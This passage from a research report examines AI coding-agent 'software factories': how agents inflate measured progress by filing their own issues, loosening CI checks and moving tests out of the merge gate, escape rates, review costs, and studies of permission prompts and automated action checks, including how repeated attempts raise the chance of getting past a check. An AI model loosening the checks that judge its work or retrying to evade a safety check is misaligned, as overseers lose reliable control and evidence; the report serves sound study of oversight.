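A benchmark keeps B and E fixed, so only a better product can raise the score. Factory agents change the product, B and E. This is endogenous feedback, in which a factory's own actions change its workload, its checks and its measured progress. Agents can raise measured progress by adding work, changing checks, or merging before an independent verdict arrives, all without intending to cheat. Jiang and Lysenko found no evidence of deliberate gaming.

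Agents filed 95% of the first factory's 704 new issues, and people filed the other 35 or so. Even if the factory fixed all 35, more than nine in ten of its 450 fixes were for problems that agents had reported. Many of these were presumably real bugs. But the number of fixes is a poor measure because a failed installation counts the same as a badly worded message, and agents can always find another badly worded message to report and fix. The number of open issues is no better. It peaked at 323, fell to about 140 and levelled off once fixes kept pace with new reports, but it would also have fallen if the agents had searched less for problems.

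Malguitou and Bichard (2026), in *We built a software factory in 10 days. Here's what we learned*, describe a factory at Ona, a company that sells software for running background agents. The factory merged 375 pull requests for a note-taking app, and its agents also graded the app on a scorecard. When the backlog ran out, an agent could read the scorecard and file an issue for anything below standard. Malguitou and Bichard credit this process with improvements that include the app's first working test suite. Ona's chief technology officer warns that teams are tempted to add too many features when output is easy to produce.

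Outside users set more of the workload at Mastra, an open-source project that gets over 100 new issues a week. Mastra says its factory has closed 50–60% of the project's issues. This is a vendor's figure, and a closed issue is not always a solved problem, but it is easier to interpret than a count of problems the factory found on its own.

Changes to checks are harder to see in the totals. Agents wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that altered the first Socket factory's CI workflows. Two language models classified the effects and judged that seven of the agents' changes loosened checks. Agents also made CI faster by moving end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole tool, to a nightly run. A change that breaks the tool can now merge hours before any of those tests fails. People reviewed all the CI changes, but nobody tested whether any of them led to an escape.

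Agents elsewhere seem to touch CI less often. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) draws on 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, and *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) summarizes it as finding that CI edits are uncommon. That is compatible with Socket's result, since 40 pull requests would be only about 7% of the 541 its factory merged. Even a few changes to the merge gate can affect every later change.

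Human review of such changes is also less common elsewhere than at Socket. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied pull requests from June and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure, a category that includes CI settings. Depending on the dataset, between 43% and 56% of these merged without outside review, with a median merge time of under 31 minutes. Passing the tests is weak evidence that a change works if the change also rewrites the procedure that tests it.

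A check can be worthless even when no agent has loosened it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. It found that for most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix had any effect.

### Escapes and the delay before release

Of the 25 known escapes in Socket's first factory, 17 broke another case of the same problem and eight left part of it unfixed. Nobody reopened any of the 25 issues, so a team that counted reopened issues, a common warning sign, would have recorded no failures.

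Bug-hunting agents filed most of the reports that revealed the escapes, and 22 of the 25 escapes were found within a day of the merge. The process that generated the factory's own work was therefore also its best protection against bad fixes. Slow releases also helped, because fixed issues took a median of 3.9 days to reach users, which left time to correct 14 escapes before they shipped. Seven shipped unrepaired, four of them before anyone had reported the fault.

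The closest outside comparison is *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which found a verified follow-up fix within 30 days for 4.5% of merged agent pull requests. The odds were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Socket's 5.6% is similar, but it counts issues rather than pull requests, and Socket had agents searching for faults. With looser matching, the same study found a possible follow-up fix for 22.9% of agent merges, so the rate depends heavily on how a follow-up fix is defined. The choice of agent may also matter. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and found that agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

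### From 450 fixes to at most 418

Jiang and Lysenko propose counting only changes that are correct, reach users and matter. The first two conditions can be applied to the existing figures:

1. The factory marked 450 issues as fixed.
2. Two releases shipped 425 of these fixes, so 25 drop out.
3. Seven of the shipped fixes had a known, unrepaired escape, which leaves 418.

The result is an upper limit because some escapes are probably still undiscovered. The correction removes only 7% of the original count and doesn't address who chose the tasks. To address that, the maintainer would rate each issue's severity on a scale fixed in advance, with broken installations above wrong messages. Pull requests that change CI would count only towards a separate goal for CI. Jiang and Lysenko have not yet applied these weights, so nobody knows how much of the 418 was valuable.

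The severity scale is their safeguard against invented work. They would wait a fixed period, such as two weeks, before counting a fix, to guard against early merging. They also propose running held-out tests before the merge, which the agents can't see or edit, to guard against loosened checks.

Socket plans to test the held-out checks in a randomized experiment. Some pull requests in the first factory will go through the normal merge gate and others through one with held-out tests. Agents that don't know which gate a change passed will search for escapes for 14 days after each merge. Socket predicts that held-out tests will reduce escapes without slowing the factory by more than a preset margin.

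To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the escape rate from 5.6% to 2.8%, the experiment needs more than 800 fixes in each group, with roughly 45 escapes in one and 22 in the other. Jiang and Lysenko expect this to take about three months at the rate of fixes late in the study, or longer because fixes in the same pull request tend to succeed or fail together. Completing 1,600 fixes in three months means about 18 a day, below the study's average of 30, so the factory had apparently slowed by the end.

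Other planned experiments would vary the factory's settings, such as how often agents run and how many issues one pull request may address. In the existing data, pull requests that fixed several issues had an escape rate of 3.9% per issue, compared with 6.6% for those that fixed one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

Keeping a check out of an agent's reach can be difficult. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a factory that one person runs for six projects, where checks outside the agent's sandbox issue signed receipts for changes that pass. But the checks run on the same virtual machine and under the same user account as the step that publishes the code, and the scheduler holds an administrator's credentials. Anything that took over that machine could alter both the check and the result.

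### Other factories have not repeated the measurement

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Socket's study. Several organizations run factories that file their own issues. They report how much of the work is merged but not how much of the merged work later fails.

GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* (2026) describes more than 100 automated agent workflows, used mostly on one project. It says that "No one can read all these outputs" except another workflow. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) reports a "100% causal chain merge rate" for an agent that reviews tests. That agent filed 19 issues, and 13 led to merged pull requests, so the 100% excludes the other six. An agent that monitors the other workflows filed 40 issues. Other agents opened 34 pull requests in response, and 14 merged. A third agent proposed nine changes to CI, including some that removed test dependencies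 it classified as unnecessary, and all nine merged. GitHub doesn't say whether any of these changes let a fault through.

Tessl, which runs another factory, claims to merge over 1,000 pull requests a week. According to the abstract of its QCon AI talk, *A Software Factory Build Report*, maintenance agents raise issues about the factory itself, and some changes merge without anyone at the company knowing they exist. The factory at Vercel's AI software project also keeps its records in a database, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says a human maintainer must approve every merge.

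Outsiders could make some of the missing measurements. Socket's records are private, but Ona and GitHub published their factories' repositories, which researchers could search for later repairs to merged fixes. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 15,000 histories of workflows that call coding agents in CI. It finds that projects frequently remove such workflows, which a study of only successful factories would miss.

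### Turning each review into a rule

Shrivu's condition, that reviews should make the review gate unnecessary, can be met only if corrections last. Ona's *building a software factory in public* describes updating the harness after an unexpected result instead of correcting the code by hand. Human work at Ona fell from 8–10 hours a day in the first three days to 2–3 in the second week. But most of the early hours went into building the factory, so the hours would have fallen even if the agents had learned nothing from corrections.

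*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a trial of the idea at Microsoft, on a platform with more than 35 services. When a reviewer's comment identifies a mistake that could recur, the engineer who received the comment adds a rule to a shared file that every agent reads at the start of a session. Agents also go through a checklist based on the rules before submitting code.

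Over four weeks, the number of behavioural rules went from 5 to 10, 16, 18 and 18. Growth may have slowed because the rules already covered the most common mistakes, or because only two sessions took place in the last week. Human reviewers supplied seven of the 18 rules, and the rest came from review bots, production errors and the system's own analysis. Two rules contradicted each other. One required agents to close every resource after use, and the other prohibited them from closing a kind of network connection that the framework managed. The team resolved the conflict by narrowing the first rule.

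The main result is that none of nine mistakes recurred in 74 "exposures" after the team added a rule against each one. This is much weaker than it sounds, because an exposure is any session that took place after the rule was added. The same few sessions therefore count again for each mistake, whether or not the agent had an opportunity to make it. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for generating code. There was also no comparison group of agents without the rules, so nobody knows how often the mistakes would have recurred without them.

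Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty also report that reviewers shifted their attention to design. Mechanical errors and style made up 14% of the comments on 36 pull requests, but the paper does not give the share from before the rules were introduced. They acknowledge most of these limits and propose a controlled test in which agents with and without the rules would work on the same queue of tasks. The test would compare the number of review comments, the rate of escapes and the reviewers' time.

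Controlled tests of instruction files have been discouraging. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), four coding agents usually followed the instructions and did more testing, but their success rate did not change significantly and their costs rose. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) took two tasks that agents had narrowly failed and found that the project's real instruction file never turned a failure into a pass. Neither experiment tested rules derived from reviews. Such a rule could prevent a familiar mistake and save a reviewer from repeating a comment, even if it did not help the agent solve a harder problem.

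Rules can also pile up and go out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners who said they changed rules mainly to correct agents' errors, usually by adding another prohibition. If the code changes later, agents may follow a prohibition that no longer makes sense.

Some failures leave too little information to write a useful rule. Hua had two language models classify 20 incidents by where the fault began, which control should have stopped it, and where the repair was made. For each question, the models marked between 8 and 13 of the incidents as undetermined or unrecorded. If it's unclear which control failed, a factory may add its new rule in the wrong place.

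Vendors promise much more. *Factory 2.0* (Grinberg and Reyes, 2026), an announcement by the company Factory, describes a system that learns from every agent session, code review and resolved incident, and becomes more capable the more a customer invests in it. The announcement names customers such as NVIDIA and Adobe but gives no measurements of escapes, review time or improvement. Elsewhere, Factory advertises "a closed-loop system for recursive self-improvement" in which the agent detects and repairs its own failures. Buildful (2026), a competitor, compared four such products, including one of Factory's, and found no independent measurement of any of them.

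### When reviewers can safely do less

Shrivu's three measures of a factory, which include the amount of review feedback, would all improve if reviewers stopped looking closely. At least 25 of the fixes from Socket's factory were wrong, yet the reviewer who approved 502 of its pull requests without requesting a change might already seem unnecessary if judged by the amount of feedback.

A team could plant known faults to tell whether reviewers are objecting less because the code is better or because they are missing more faults. Suppose reviewers correctly object to 20 of 100 changes in a factory's first month and to five of 100 in its sixth. In both months, the team also slips in 20 changes with known faults, which it withdraws before they can merge. If reviewers catch 16 of the 20 each time, they find about 80% of faults, so the number of faulty changes fell from about 25 to about six. If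 they catch only four in the sixth month, they find about 20% of faults, so about 25 changes were still faulty and the factory has not improved.

Agents could take over some of the reviewing instead. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on bugs that people had confirmed in real projects. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of them in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where agents more often needed project knowledge that was not in the change itself. Rules from earlier reviews might supply some of that knowledge.

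These scores don't establish whether agents review better than people. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that surfaced only afterwards. Because the bugs were grouped by whether people had caught them, neither figure allows a fair comparison with human reviewers. The benchmark also doesn't penalize false alarms. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that projects should already drop mandatory human review for most changes and keep it for matters such as architecture and critical security code. Supporting that claim would require comparing agent and human review on the same new changes.

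The most direct test would be to skip human review for a random selection of low-risk changes and have independent testers look for escapes in both the reviewed and unreviewed groups. Few factories merge enough changes for this. A team would need about 1,300 fixes in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting a rise in escapes from 5.6% to 8.4%, and Abnormal's Nora had merged only a little over 360 pull requests by October. A smaller factory would have to rely on planted faults or accept that it could detect only a much larger rise.

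## Whether more code becomes more and better software

Factories usually report their output in merged pull requests, but a large increase in merged code can lead to a smaller increase in releases and a still smaller increase in use. The gain can also shrink later if the extra code makes the product harder to maintain.

### How much of the code comes from agents

The largest count comes from Octoverse, GitHub's annual report. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and over 40%, or about 110 million, in September. Developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September, more than triple the number two years earlier. Isshiki (一色) cautions that AI does not explain all of this growth.

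Other counts are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an independent tracker, found visible signs of agent use in 21% of a sample of public pull requests at the end of October. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests across 224 organizations with AI projects. Both counts rely on visible signs, so they probably miss some of the agents' work.

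The reported share of agent-written code depends at least as much on what counts as agent-written as on how it is measured. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) says that agents are "responsible for" more than 70% of code changes submitted at Uber. In *Agentic SDLC at Uber*, company engineers Medisetty and Huda (2026) say only that more than 70% of pull requests involve an agent, which could include changes where the developer wrote most of the code. The figure closest to what a software factory does comes from a talk published by DX, in which an Uber speaker says that one in nine pull requests comes from background agents with no human author.

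Stripe's *Minions* uses the stricter definition. The payments company merges over 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, up from about 1,000 when it first described the system, and people review all of them.

All these figures measure activity and would be the same if the changes were trivial. A high merge rate doesn't show that the software got better either. In Octoverse, the share of agent-drafted pull requests that merged within two weeks rose from 83% in February to 90% in September, while the rate for other pull requests stayed at about 86%. Agents may have improved, or projects may have become less strict. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, in which 81.2% merged when one person handled them and 80.3% when several did. The study did not measure how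 many of the changes later needed repair.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a company with several hundred engineers told them to double their productivity within a year by using AI. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

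The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, and a comparison with developers who never used AI would be misleading because early adopters were already far more productive. The researchers therefore measured how each developer's output changed after adopting AI, and compared that change with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 30% after adoption and the colleagues' output rose by 10% over the same months, the estimated effect would be 1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18, a gain of 18%.

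Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 12% at first, and the gain grew with use. At the level of use in April 2026, He and colleagues' preferred estimate is 1.46 times the output without AI, well below the raw doubling. Even this could be too high, because productive developers also accumulate more AI use. Two other methods, designed for people adopting at different times, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

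The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled per developer, and those for bug fixes rose 2.6-fold. The rise in bug fixes could mean that developers finally had time for old bugs or that the new code contained more bugs. The researchers had no ticket data to tell which.

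The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reverted an earlier change did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But this measure can miss faults, because developers often repair them with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At Socket, nobody even reopened the issues behind the 25 known escapes.

Code review also changed during the study. The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. A stable revert rate is less reassuring when people review less of the code, because they may also notice fewer faults.

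Other evidence on review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few very productive people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request.

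He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company paid for AI tools without limits on users or tokens, encouraged experiments, and had many new codebases. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. A company with mostly old code will probably gain less than this one did.

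### From code to releases and users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from writing code through to shipping it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as AI tools progressed from autocomplete to agents that work alone. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of all these tools.

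| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The comparison with the previous year could also reflect other changes since then, but the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. GitHub's totals show a similar but milder pattern. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) reports that monthly commits grew sixfold in a year and merged pull requests fourfold.

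Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links in the release process. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the new version, and more code does little to replace that work. The elasticity of substitution between the agents' output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.25. A value of zero would mean that neither could replace the other.

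A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. If the two are equally important, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. With 17.3 times as much code, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing to that. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. These figures assume that the two have equal weight, and the researchers' model has several stages, but the conclusion is the same as in Amdahl's law. Once code is plentiful, a factory gains more by reducing the human work around each change than by writing more code.

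But the number of releases is an imperfect measure of what reaches users, because a team can put twice as many improvements into each release without releasing more often. So Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, less at Google Play, and hardly at all at SourceForge. The new apps' total use in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest number of users.

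Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them. The data cannot separate these explanations. The data also concern new apps, while most of the factories in this report change existing products, many of them for businesses. A fix to a product's sales report would not appear in these figures even if every customer benefited. Neither Demirer and colleagues nor He and colleagues measured revenue.

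### Whether developers finish sooner

METR ran experiments in which experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. In the first experiment, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). AI tools have changed a great deal since then.

METR (2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

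METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, probably also because pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

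Withholding such tasks can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on seven and an hour and a half on each of the other three, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.5. If the developer submits only the first seven, the experiment will show no gain. Some participants also failed to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and others had trouble reporting their hours because they did something else while an agent worked. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

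The last of these problems would be worse in a factory, where an agent may run for six hours while its supervisor works on other things. Hours per task would then measure neither the wait for the result nor the supervisor's effort. In a later survey, from May 2026, METR asked separately about speed and about value to the developer's team or leadership.

When code is easier to write, people make different decisions about what to build. With an agent, a developer might add an animated chart that would have taken a week by hand. The developer would not have spent a week on it otherwise, so counting a week saved overstates the benefit. Epoch AI makes this point about its own estimates of how long pull requests would have taken without AI.

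Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to infer research productivity from code (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

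The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That is doubtful, because Demirer and colleagues found that lines grew about seven times as much as pull requests. Isshiki reports that the Japanese company freee had 1.9 times as many pull requests in September 2026 as a year earlier, but 3.95 times as many changed lines. Some of those lines may be useful tests or larger features, but if many are padding, eight times the code implies a much smaller gain in research.

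### Software that has to keep changing

Code that merges and reaches users within a day may need further changes for years, but most benchmarks test a single repair. *SWE-EVO* (2025) tests larger changes, and one task can combine the work of several pull requests. It checks the new behaviour and also runs an average of 793 tests per task to see whether the agent has broken anything that worked before.

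According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, the tasks involve an average of 21 files. GPT-5 with the OpenHands harness solved 21% of them, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. One reason for the gap may be the number of chances to break something. If each of 793 tests had an independent 99.9% chance of still passing after the change, all of them would pass only 45% of the time. Real tests are not independent, since one mistake can break many at once, so the calculation only illustrates how small risks add up.

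The 21% is not a good estimate of what agents can do now, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and *SWE-EVO* limited agents to 100 steps with a medium reasoning setting. Each task ends after one large change, so the benchmark does not measure what happens when agents repeatedly build on their own code.

An agent that stayed with a project could remember lessons from earlier changes, which might offset some of this difficulty. So far the gains from memory look small. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* cites experiments on six coding benchmarks in which lessons from other kinds of task improved results by 3.7% on average. General routines for checking work carried over best, while detailed records of earlier jobs sometimes made agents perform worse.

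He and colleagues also review research on the quality of AI-assisted code, which has mixed results. Some studies find that AI adds technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. Others find that agents' code changes more often after it is written, and that maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. However, a controlled experiment found no penalty when developers later extended code that others had written with AI. Because people helped write that code, the result may not apply to a dark factory.

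Automation can also help with maintenance. Octoverse counts over 30 million merged pull requests from Dependabot, a GitHub tool that updates the outside packages a program uses. Updates that reduce known security flaws arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. These figures still only count activity, but unlike an arbitrary new feature, each security update addresses a known problem.

A codebase can pass every test and still become harder to change, because tests check what a program does now, not how much work the next change will take. Suppose a sales product has ten reports, and an agent gives each report its own copy of the code that decides which orders to count. All ten reports are correct, so every test passes. Then the company decides to leave out cancelled orders. This would take one edit in a shared function, but an agent that finds each of the ten copies 95% of the time will find all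 ten only about 60% of the time. The old tests will not reveal a missed copy unless they include a cancelled order in that report.

At OpenAI, Lopopolo's clean-up agents look for this kind of duplication. A more direct check would be to have the same agent make the same small change to an old and a recent version of the codebase, then compare the tokens it used and the tests it broke. If the change consistently took more work in the recent version, the factory would be making its own codebase harder to change.

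He and colleagues found that agents helped less in older repositories, but could not tell whether this was because the code had accumulated years of complications or because it used older programming languages and tools. Today's gains in new repositories may fade as those repositories age if accumulated complications were the cause, but may last if it was the older languages and tools.

### What a merged change costs

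At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer used $856 of tokens in Claude Code in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request, up from under $2 in July 2025. Some of the increase comes from developers switching to Claude Code from Cursor, whose costs the calculation leaves out. The $19 is close to the $17 per merged change in Socket's first factory.

Uber's experience shows why the price of tokens is a poor guide to the cost of a code change. Axios reports that the company used up its budget in the first quarter of 2026 but has kept AI spending stable since April, even though weekly requests from agents have grown 9.4 times since February. Uber (2026) says it has cut the cost of 1,000 model requests by almost 34% from the peak, and the cost of a session by 52%. A merged change could still become more expensive if agents need more requests or sessions to produce it.

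Every proposed change, even one that never merges, also uses computing time for CI. GitHub's chief operating officer, quoted in Willison (2026), said that use of its CI service had grown from 500 million minutes a week in 2023 to 1 billion in 2025 and 2.1 billion in one week of April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, GitHub added 4 million processor cores in 2026 to keep up with the increase in code.

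The cost of reviewers' time and later repairs is harder to find in companies' accounts. A rough formula for the full cost is

cost per merged change = (agent + CI + review) / merge rate + escape rate × cost of an escape

A rough estimate of the cost of a merged change can use $19 per attempt for the agent and a merge rate of 85%, both from He and colleagues, and the 5.6% escape rate from Socket's first factory. The other figures are assumptions: $2 per attempt for CI, $30 for 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, and $500 for an average escape, including the harm to customers. Each merged change then costs $60 to produce and $28 for escapes, or $88 in total. The agent accounts for about a quarter of this, so the total would still be about $66 if tokens were free.

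Dropping human review would save about $35 per merged change. If each escaped defect cost $500, that would pay off as long as the escape rate stayed below about 12.7%. At $5,000 per escape, the rate would have to stay below 6.3%, barely above the rate with review. A missing row in a sales report might well cost about $500, while a security breach could cost far more than $5,000.

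## Human oversight, responsibility and incidents

Code review usually takes more human time than any other form of oversight, but a factory that drops it still has five other points where people can intervene.

| Point of oversight | What it can catch | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | A wrong goal, or a change that nobody needs | Minutes per task, plus the wait for a reader |
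| Limiting permissions | Any action outside the limits | Setup, and more setup for each new tool |
| Approving actions | A dangerous command before it runs | Seconds each, up to hundreds of times a day |
| Reviewing code | Faults that a reader can see in the change | Perhaps 15 minutes per change |
| Watching production | Faults that have already reached users | Regular attention, or alerts that somebody must answer |
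| Stopping the system | Further damage | Lost work, and the time to restart safely |

Suppose an agent is fixing the missing spreadsheet row. A person who reads its plan can stop it from rewriting the whole export module before it writes any code. If the agent has no credential for the customer database, it cannot damage the database even when nobody is watching. This restriction needs upkeep because somebody has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Where people approve actions, the agent waits for consent before it runs a command. A code reviewer might notice that the fix also adds an empty row to every invoice. Monitoring would reveal this only after customers had received the invoices, and stopping the factory would do nothing about the ones already sent.

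Review time grows with output. Socket's first factory merged about 35 changes a day. If each takes 15 minutes to review, one person would need 8.75 hours, more than a normal working day. Reviewers also have to read changes that never merge. If 85% merge, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, 35 merges require about 41 reviews, which take just over ten hours. On the factory's busiest day, with 115 merges, the merged changes alone would have taken nearly 29 hours. The reviewer who approved 502 of Socket's pull requests in about two weeks must have averaged less than 15 minutes on each or spent most of their working time on review.

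A team that reads only the riskiest seven of 35 changes needs an hour and three quarters, but it has to know in advance which ones are risky. Waiting for approval can also take longer than reading the change. On the Nora ticket from September, the second engineer approved 54 minutes after the first.

### Approving actions out of habit

The best data on how people approve agents' actions come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Most single actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

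Anthropic tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

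The company then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their refusals to the check's would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. People who see a prompt only when the check is unsure might pay more attention, but the experiment didn't test that.

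Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own systems. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't.

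An agent that keeps trying has more chances to get past a check. In a trial by the safety company Apollo Research, the improved check missed 7% of synthetic attacks. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, and the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is about 20%. Limiting retries therefore matters, although real attempts are not independent and are usually less hostile than these synthetic attacks.

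Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced the same for most of its other apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes actions themselves, such as changes to production infrastructure. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a pull request for him, he checks its comments before other teams see them.

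### How many defects review agents find

Agents are the obvious substitute when people have too little time to review. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 known bugs from SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, the systems reviewed the pull request that had apparently introduced it, with the whole codebase available. The best systems found about a third of all the bugs and between 45% and 49% of the most serious ones.

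Google's commercial code reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although language-model judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team could therefore easily pick a poor reviewer if it judged by how sensible the comments sounded. Measuring how many planted or known faults each reviewer finds is a better test.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what merges, but their result doesn't fully support this. The projects had merged all these pull requests, so any human reviewers had missed all 174 bugs. An agent that finds a third of the bugs people missed would be a valuable addition to human review, but the benchmark cannot show whether agents or people would find more bugs in new changes.

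The strongest model in the test was GPT-5.2, and newer models may do much better. In Yang and colleagues' study, an agent using Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that had surfaced only after a merge. The two studies used different sets of bugs, so the difference between the results does not measure progress, but the higher result makes one third a poor estimate of what current agents can do.

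When an AI product reviews agent-written code, it is often the same product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Only 8.8% had a review attributable to an AI product, but in 84% of those cases, at least one of these reviews came from the product that wrote the code. The first review typically arrived within minutes.

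Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found no sign that products review their own work more leniently. Three of the four products that both write and review left 58–65% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests, though a small number of heavily criticized changes account for most of the difference. But comment counts don't capture faults that the author and the reviewer both miss. The data also don't show how many of these pull requests a person reviewed as well.

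### Whether anyone needs to read the code

StrongDM forbids human code review in its software factory and treats reading code as an obstacle. The evidence on approvals gives this position some support. A person who has to review 35 changes a day will probably review them badly, and a tired reviewer's approval may be worse than none if others rely on it. Customers also care about what the product does, which outcome tests measure more directly than code review does.

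Osmani argues in *The Factory Model* that agents now write code much faster than anyone can verify it, and that until verification catches up, human review "is the safety system". He thinks reviewing gets harder as agents' code improves, because the remaining mistakes look right and are easy to miss in a casual reading. He therefore expects engineers to need a better understanding of their systems than before.

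Stanford Law School makes a different objection. It accepts that agents may write better code than people, but warns that engineers could gradually stop reading the code as their confidence in it grows, and lose the skills needed to catch a serious failure. When the code did fail years later, nobody would know why or how to repair it.

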